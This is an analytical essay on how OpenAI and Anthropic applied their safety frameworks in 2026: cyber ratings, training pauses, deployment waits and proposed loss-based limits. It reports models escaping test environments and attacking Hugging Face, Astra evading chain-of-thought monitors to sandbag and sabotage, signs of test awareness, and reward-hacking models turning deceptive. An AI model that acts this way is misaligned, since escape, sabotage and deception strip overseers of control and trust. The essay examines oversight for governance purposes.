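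The evidence for the rating was strong. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found a way to break out of the browser and run commands on the computer, and a way to give an ordinary user's account full control.

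OpenAI might have had more trouble deciding how to rate Astra under the 2023 definition, because success against one browser and one operating system falls far short of success across all software. OpenAI did not change the second test, about new kinds of attack on hardened targets, and Astra might still have met it. The 2025 rewording therefore probably made it easier to give Astra the highest rating, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had been moving the threshold out of its models' reach.

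### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

The framework's duty to halt applies to a model that has Critical ability. On a strict reading, if Astra had that ability on 7 August, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of the model until the company had specified the safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met the stricter requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold.

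OpenAI has two defences. First, in early August it was unsure whether the model was Critical, and the framework calls for extra safeguards but no halt when a model is only forecast to become Critical. Second, the new controls may have been the safeguards OpenAI had to specify, in which case the halt ended almost as soon as it began. Both readings are plausible, but the announcements never identify any set of controls as the Critical standard, so outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI thought it had met the condition for resuming work.

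OpenAI declared Astra Critical in the same post in which it judged the safeguards sufficient, so it never officially had a Critical model without adequate protection and never had to choose whether to halt. Nothing suggests that OpenAI held back the finding for this reason, and it had acted on its doubts more than three weeks earlier. But if a duty begins only when a company makes a formal finding, the company can decide when the duty begins. A better rule would require a halt once the company can no longer rule out the Critical ability, and would name the safeguards needed to end the halt.

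OpenAI planned less well than it responded. In a hypothetical case from 2023, staff had six months' warning of a critical model, but in 2026 the company reached its conclusion within days of testing a model it had already built. It had also expected to revise the framework before this happened but did not, so it had to decide what the highest level required while developing a model that might have reached that level and looking ahead to its release. Research on self-control suggests this is a bad time to write a rule.

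### How strong the safeguards were

OpenAI had to defend against people who would misuse Astra and against harmful actions by Astra itself. On a set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. OpenAI therefore also screens conversations with separate classifiers, watches high-risk accounts more closely, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work.

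According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that these safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. A company that only wanted to appear careful would be unlikely to inconvenience its customers this way.

The framework asks staff to set a minimum result for each safeguard. In its 1 September post, OpenAI published the score of 91.5% but no minimum, so readers could not tell whether Astra had passed easily, barely passed, or faced a standard chosen after the test.

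OpenAI's evidence about Astra's own behaviour is mixed. In July, some of the company's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI firm Hugging Face. Staff then built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its main safety document for the model. The revised card adds that a model is not proven reliable just because no failures were observed, and that readers should also consider signs that the model had detected it was being tested.

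OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. This safeguard had become weaker. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company acknowledged that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

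The 2025 framework already covered this problem. If a model with High or Critical abilities can undermine its safeguards, the listed response is to require safeguards that work anyway. OpenAI replied that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company therefore relies more on its alignment tests, whose limits it had to explain after the release. Under the 2023 text, it would have needed "dependable evidence" of alignment, and its results might not have qualified.

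### The dispute over the Preparedness team

While these events were under way, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) wrote that, according to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and hacking, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company reportedly called this streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Constantin worried that no single team now had an overall view of the risks.

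OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin added the denial to the article and conceded that OpenAI should have had a chance to comment before publication.

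In both accounts, specialists in different areas lead the work, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team. Either way, the reorganisation probably did not breach the framework. The 2023 version made the Preparedness team responsible for monthly reports to the company's leaders and board, but the 2025 version assigns the framework's main duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the leaders and a board committee. The practical question is whether anyone below the chief executive still has the job of weighing all of a model's dangers together, and OpenAI's statement suggests that Jain does.

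### A revision that has not appeared

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards in both training and release. Journalists called this a rewrite, as in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late September, OpenAI issued guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify them. In November, it described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December, so its practice has changed faster than its written policy.

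This order lets staff learn which controls work before they write them down, which avoids the kind of guesswork Karnofsky regretted in Anthropic's first policy. But until OpenAI publishes the new text, outsiders have to judge the company by a document OpenAI itself considers inadequate, and managers can relax a practice more quietly than they can amend a published rule.

OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Published in May 2026, it uses the same definition of Critical hacking ability for its top tier. It bars the release of a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable and commits OpenAI to publishing major changes within 30 days. It does not include OpenAI's strongest promise, the instruction to halt development, which is in the Preparedness Framework, a policy OpenAI did not write to satisfy a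 law.

### Whether the line held

OpenAI did not change its threshold for Critical hacking ability when Astra approached it, and it announced the result even though this delayed a valuable product. In a similar position, NASA's managers decided that burned O-rings were within the acceptable range.

The threshold also seems to have led OpenAI to add safeguards, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had begun tightening its controls after that incident, before it suspected that Astra was Critical, but it attributes some measures to the finding of 7 August. From that date it applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. It had previously required that monitoring only for training and testing. Karnofsky gives a similar account of how Anthropic's policy led to its defences against jailbreaks.

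In practice, OpenAI weakened the instruction to halt into a rule that work could continue wherever the new controls were in place. That may well have been sensible, since some of the work was safety research, which the 2023 version had explicitly allowed to continue. But OpenAI made this decision after the model existed, and nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

Astra has also reached Critical, the highest level, for hacking, so a successor that is much better at breaking into computers will receive the same rating. The halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies safeguards for that level, and the company can now argue that it has. It will still review each new model, but no further threshold will force it to stop. Unless the revised framework adds another threshold, staff will be tempted to compare each new model with Astra, which they have already judged safe enough to release.

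## The pauses of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each twice held back some of its most valuable work. Neither had published a rule specifying when it would stop, how long it would wait, and what would justify restarting. If labs reliably stop when it matters, limits fixed years ahead are less important, and Anthropic gave up little when it withdrew its promise to pause.

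| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | Its models' attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be Critical for hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model got limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Tests of the safeguards | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and new attempts to break the safeguards |
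| Anthropic, no end date, disclosed 30 November | Filters against misuse fell below its standard | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Better filters |
| Anthropic, at least six weeks, announced 30 November | No incident; the company raised its standard | Pretraining of its next model | Other research, and sales of existing models | Satisfaction with progress on safety and security |

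In every case the company made the decision itself.

### Two stops after two escapes

The August announcement covered several overlapping pauses. Right after the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff used smaller runs to look for more evidence of alignment.

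OpenAI attributes the slowdown to both the attack and the evidence about Astra. But *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the two-week pause to late July, before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, so the attack was probably the main cause.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always promised to act if it "felt" that its models' abilities were outpacing its safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A promise that depends on what managers feel is a personal rule without a bright line. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest report, but by the end of November Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, was holding back.

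OpenAI's August fixes proved insufficient within five weeks. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Before resuming, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, which means attacking their own safeguards to find weaknesses. These conditions were clearer than August's because each was a task that staff could finish. But OpenAI wrote them after it had stopped, and did not say how much red-teaming would be enough.

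The security work seems to have been serious. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI fixed these before resuming training on 1 October. The exercise also revealed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many companies use. OpenAI decided to stop training the model that had reached the internet and planned a new run instead.

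### Who decides when to start again

A lab that has just lost control of a model knows the most about what went wrong, but also has the most to gain from declaring the problem solved. In August, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on clearer rules for "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) argues that welcoming outside auditors is not enough, because they may see the evidence only after the lab has decided.

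In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected the safeguards it was using, but Reuters reported three weeks after the restart that neither organisation had verified this.

OpenAI wrote rules in advance for stopping individual runs. Under the system it described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

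By November, OpenAI had removed some of that discretion. Runs now pause automatically when monitoring detects that a model has broken out and reached the live internet, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026). A central control system can also block a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and output from the most advanced models stops if that system fails.

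After two improvised pauses, OpenAI decided that at least some stops should not depend on anyone's judgement at the time. Internet access suits such a rule because a model either has it or does not. Whether a model is aligned enough to continue training is much harder to detect automatically, and OpenAI has published no comparable trigger for stopping all its frontier training.

These safeguards may slow work more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. If a lab's total computing power is fixed, about 83% of it is left for that work. Over a year, the loss is equivalent to stopping the work for about two months.

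### Anthropic stops without an incident

OpenAI's pauses followed visible failures. A lab that stops only after a failure will be too late if the first one is a catastrophe. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company can act early. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay, and that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time.

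Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge collection of data. The company says it will wait longer if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by then, but the essay gives no test for satisfactory progress.

Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders cannot tell how much safer the systems became without knowing how serious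 these issues were, but moving engineers indefinitely could matter more than the six weeks.

The pretraining delay and Anthropic's pause on releases affect different models, though some news reports merged the two. The release pause applies to new models that were otherwise due to launch. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), so it postponed some launches until it could improve the classifiers. It also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

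The release pause works like an if-then commitment, because Anthropic must have a stronger filter before it releases a stronger model. The condition for restarting is clear, but Anthropic hasn't given outsiders a way to check it. A company can measure how many dangerous requests a filter misses and how many harmless ones it blocks, so Anthropic could turn the standard into a bright line by publishing the scores it requires.

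Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model although its written policy did not require it to. A defender in the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* argues that the policy did not fail, since a model can be dangerous in ways the policy was never meant to cover. This defence is fair, but it is also a reason not to rely on written thresholds alone, because managers who can act only when a rule applies will miss dangers that nobody anticipated.

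### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial". He writes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese labs. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, and about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese lab.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reaches a very different figure. In its model, the delay makes dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, about a twentieth of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

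The figure is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping research and development. Its staff can still look for better algorithms, run experiments and train existing models further. Anthropic recovers much of the lost time because a run that starts in January can use what the staff learn in the meantime, and so may produce a better model than a November run would have.

Amodei compares the delay with the gap between competitors, while Lifland estimates when AI will become dangerous. A late model could lose Anthropic customers even if dangerous abilities arrived almost on schedule. Each has a reason to prefer his own measure. Amodei wants credit for a sacrifice, and Lifland's group wants labs to pause AI research as soon as possible because it thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

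Neither figure measures how much safer the next model will be. If six weeks of security work prevents someone from stealing the model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous abilities by only two days. Anthropic's pause is much better suited to giving safety work time to catch up than to slowing the whole field.

The delay may also be smaller than it looks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that using such a public statement as cover would be an egregious deception that an employee would probably expose. Both points are reasonable. Outsiders can find out whether pretraining starts in January, but they have to take the company's word that it would otherwise have started in November.

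### A fortnight before a new model can help build the next

Amodei announced another limit in the same essay. After training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps build a stronger successor. Amodei recommends that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, and says that Anthropic may lengthen its own.

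A 14-day wait delays progress only by the extra work that the new model would have done in that time. If the new model would double the speed of research, the lab does in 14 days without it what would have taken 7 days with it, so it loses 7 days. With a speedup of only 30%, it loses about 3 days. The wait therefore delays progress most when AI is accelerating research the most, which is also when delay is most valuable. It also recurs with each new frontier model, unlike a postponed training run.

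This helps explain why Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait than from the six-week delay. He estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout a period of rapid acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from one group's model, and the possible outcomes vary widely.

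Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of runaway self-improvement and AI at a critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days before each would delay the critical level by at most 84 days, or by about 42 if each model doubled the speed of research. That would allow some extra testing but give governments very little time to respond.

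### Whether 14 days is a bright line

A lab can dispute the result of a biology test, but not how many days have passed since 1 December. People can still disagree about when the wait required by Anthropic's rule starts, which models the rule covers and what work it forbids.

A model has no single creation date, because a lab trains it in stages and saves intermediate versions, any of which might already be useful for research. Anthropic starts counting the 14 days "after training", so staff could perhaps use a nearly finished version before the count begins.

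The wording on which models qualify appears to cover any improvement on the best existing one, but the version Amodei proposes for legislation covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A lab could then release many small improvements and claim that none was significant, which is a familiar form of erosion. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement.

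The forbidden work is still harder to define. During the fortnight, Anthropic may use the new model for safety research, security and ordinary business, while it continues to use its older models for capabilities work. Much of the new model's permitted use is desirable, since a stronger model may be the best tool for finding its own flaws. But better software for running experiments helps both safety and capabilities researchers, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. If the same engineers do both kinds of work, the model's records may show what it did but not what the work was for.

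Anthropic can also waive its 14-day wait. The company calls the wait an experiment, so it could stop without breaking a promise, and Amodei's announcement sets no penalty. He says the company hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. Until then, the wait is a personal rule with a precise length.

Anthropic could tighten the rule without changing the length of the wait. It could start the count when staff first use a finished model for any purpose, publish that date, and require written approval for every use in research during the wait. The outside evaluators now working inside the company could then compare the approvals with its records. These changes would make exceptions harder to forget, though they would not settle every dispute about what counts as capabilities research.

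Even a weak version gives a lab useful practice at slowing down this way, which is partly why Lifland welcomes the experiment. Anthropic may learn which teams cannot work without the newest model and which exceptions they ask for, and it would be better to learn this before a law requires a 90-day wait.

### What short pauses reveal about patience

The pauses show that labs can stop without a binding promise. OpenAI stopped for 11 days in September and Anthropic put off a major training run, each apparently without waiting for the other to agree, although the experts Fortune quoted in July saw no credible way for one company to slow down alone. OpenAI reports great cost and delay to its research, and it abandoned further training of one model.

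But even an impatient agent will accept a short delay. The agent in the earlier example prefers 60 units now to 100 one period later, but it would wait for the 100 if the delay were shorter than two thirds of a period, because 100 / (1 + 2/3) = 60. If a period is a quarter of a year, that is nearly nine weeks. The two OpenAI pauses and the six weeks Anthropic has announced are shorter than this. The numbers are only illustrative, but a lab's willingness to wait a few weeks is weak evidence that it would wait a year.

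OpenAI also had little choice but to be seen to respond. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters. Continuing as normal after a second escape might have hurt it more than an 11-day stop. As Mowshowitz (2026) says of Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into it in ways outsiders cannot see.

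Investors did not treat Anthropic's announcement as bad news. Its shares rose by 7% to 8% in early trading that day. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion in a record share offering 11 days earlier. One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially after a weekend of rumours that the company had found a way to defeat encryption. But investors would probably have sold if they had expected a six-week pause to do serious commercial damage.

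The gap between Anthropic's own policy and what Amodei wants from all labs is more informative. He recommends that all labs wait 60 to 90 days but has adopted a 14-day wait for his own. This is how managers under pressure from rivals would behave. Amodei still describes stopping AI development altogether as "infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

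The timing of disclosure matters if one company's pause is meant to encourage others. OpenAI reported its two-week pause only after it had ended, too late for a rival to match it. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay with at least a month left, so a competitor had time to respond.

If the safeguards are not ready in January, Anthropic will have to either start without them or extend a delay that already equals almost half of a three-month lead. Unlike the original six-week delay, a longer one could put the company behind a rival, and Anthropic has published no rule for deciding between the two options.

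## OpenAI's proposal for common limits on pretraining loss

Anthropic chose the length of its own training delay and will judge for itself when to end it. Eight days before it announced the delay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all labs promise not to exceed a shared numerical limit until they could monitor their models better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes basing the limit largely on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A lab can calculate loss to three decimal places, which would make the limit precise. But loss falls smoothly as models improve, so the curve doesn't show the level at which they become dangerous.

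### What pretraining loss measures

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss on that token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1.39 |
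| Third | 1/8 | 2.08 |

The average loss is 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so the perplexity is about 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order, and the "log-perplexity" that OpenAI publishes is the average loss.

Pachocki cares about prediction because good predictors are also good compressors. He thinks modern AI mostly uses the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a huge body of text, and that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression. Loss also has a practical advantage, since a lab can measure it the same way whether people or AI systems did the research.

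### A smooth curve and a window

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave the correct token rose from about 37% to at least 45%.

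Most of that fall was recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and warns that labs may not be testing for them. He also expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well at that level, and models to become more aware of when they are being trained or tested. He wants labs to agree, by the time anyone first uses such a model, on how to evaluate it and how to challenge the safety arguments for it.

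Pachocki also proposed common limits on pretraining loss. Labs would commit to stay above a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. This is an if-then commitment whose condition is a numerical loss threshold. Pachocki did not set the first limit at 0.70 or any other value.

If labs chose 0.70, they would have little time to prepare. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about eight months at the recent rate, but four and a half years at the earlier one. Research on preference reversals suggests that managers should commit to a limit while the tempting model is still distant, so the faster recent rate is a reason to settle the limit soon.

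The faster curve may be partly an artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement produced the curve's shape, and that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text. Ord also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on code in particular.

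Another difficulty is that the loss curve is smooth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A lab that has promised to stop at 0.70 cannot show that 0.699 is any more dangerous than 0.701, which puts it in the self-torturer's position. But an arbitrary limit can work if everyone keeps using the same one. The EU's 3% deficit limit had little theory behind it, and it probably restrained governments anyway.

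The milestone for going further is vague, because a lab could call almost any new monitoring tool a successor to the old one. Even with a precise limit, labs could still disagree about when they may exceed it. They could make the milestone clearer by agreeing on a result, such as the share of planted sabotage attempts that a monitor must catch, but they still might not know whether it was safe to continue. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that continuing is safe, or is likely to find out soon.

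### What Altman and Brockman left open

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control of the future, and that every leading lab should be willing to commit to this.

OpenAI's proposal says that labs should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that they must show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be,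 who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Until labs settle those points, each lab would be following a personal rule.

The limits can also evolve as confidence in safety techniques increases "and as human capabilities grow", according to the essay as quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). If human capabilities include what people can do with AI's help, each stronger model would help justify a looser limit for the next. Measuring loss would not prevent this, because loss measures how well a model predicts a text and cannot show how far the model exceeds people.

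Reece contrasts Altman and Brockman's essay with Amodei's, published the same day. Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how far it gets ahead of people. A lab could obey a speed limit and still eventually reach any level of ability. It could also obey a limit on ability but reach that limit so quickly that its monitoring wasn't ready.

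### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Most importantly, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as assistants. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

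| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index combines results from many tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty on the same scale, so a model doesn't have to take every test to get a score. On the scale used by the research group Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 is therefore large, but pretraining loss did not reflect it.

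An agreement among labs not to go below a pretraining loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan works for a rival and uses his own company's index, but other evidence supports him. OpenAI's published curve is nearly flat for the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, though its models improved greatly in that time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which rely more on reinforcement learning. These models improved about two to three times as fast as others. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the gap may be smaller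 on other tasks.

### How much a cap on loss would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much models would still improve if labs could no longer lower their loss. He used loss and release date to predict the scores on Epoch AI's index of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

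At those rates, a 10-point gain that now takes nine months would take about 17 months. Ivanov says this slowdown might be the right amount, but he describes it as the most a cap could achieve, because labs that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. He is also unsure whether results from open models apply to the leading closed ones.

Kaplan also objects to this shift of effort. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to cheat if cheating earns rewards. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes research published by Anthropic in November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive and evaded monitoring. A limit that pushed labs towards more reinforcement learning could therefore make each new model more dangerous for its level of ability, even if it slowed the growth in ability.

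Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on models' abilities, because a lab under such a limit can keep improving its methods. When the limit rises, or when someone steals the methods, the accumulated progress takes effect all at once. He would rather limit computing power or make labs wait before using new models. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase thinks loss is a much better basis for a limit than computing power alone, because more efficient training is a large part of the recent acceleration. A more efficient lab could train a much stronger model without exceeding a cap on computing power, but the model's loss would be lower.

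### Making a model look worse than it is

Companies usually manipulate test scores to make their products look better, but to get around a limit on loss, a lab would have to make its model look worse. This may be easy. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains one, but it could be extremely capable in every other way.

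A subtler version would be harder to notice. Suppose one token in every hundred of the test text is a certain symbol, and the model would normally give it a 50% probability when it occurs. The lab trains the model to give it one chance in a million. The average loss rises by

(ln 0.5 − ln 0.000001) / 100 ≈ 0.13

With this trick, a model with a true loss of 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window, would score 0.82 and appear weaker than models OpenAI has already built. That would hide nearly six years of progress at the pre-2026 rate, and later training could undo the trick.

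An inspector who checked the model's prediction for each token, and not just the average loss, would catch something this crude. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, as long as nobody deliberately sabotages the model's predictions on the test text. Kaplan raises the less blatant possibility that a lab could change the figure through its choice of training set-up or test format. The lab may have honest reasons for those choices, but outsiders might not be able to tell whether it does, as with Anthropic's changes to its testing rules.

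### More measures, less clarity

Kaplan wants labs to track several measures together, including models' overall ability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear than a model's skill at predicting code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

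Pachocki had also written about limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using loss alone but not against the whole proposal. The two men disagree less than the exchange suggests, since both want shared measures and accept that no single measure is enough.

But adding measures makes a limit less clear unless labs also agree how to combine them. If a lab has to stop only when every measure crosses its threshold, it can continue by keeping one measure below its threshold. If it has to stop when any one measure crosses, the rule is much harder to evade, but false alarms are more common. For example, if four measures each have an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there will be at least one false alarm in about 34% of years. A lab that stops unnecessarily one year in three will soon want to change the rule, with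 good reason.

Loss can also be measured exactly, whereas METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was very uncertain, but loss misses much of what matters. One way to use both measures is to require a lab to pause for a full outside assessment when a model reaches a set loss, and to base the decision about whether it may continue on that assessment. Loss is better suited to timing the assessment than to determining whether a model is safe.

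### Why two labs' figures cannot share a limit yet

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and some code is easier to predict, so their losses aren't directly comparable. Neither company can easily give its code to a competitor for testing, and a lab that trained on the test text would get a misleadingly low loss.

Labs also divide text into tokens differently. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 20 on the same passage, the one that divides the passage into more tokens will have a lower loss per token.

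| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 25 | 32 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.63 |
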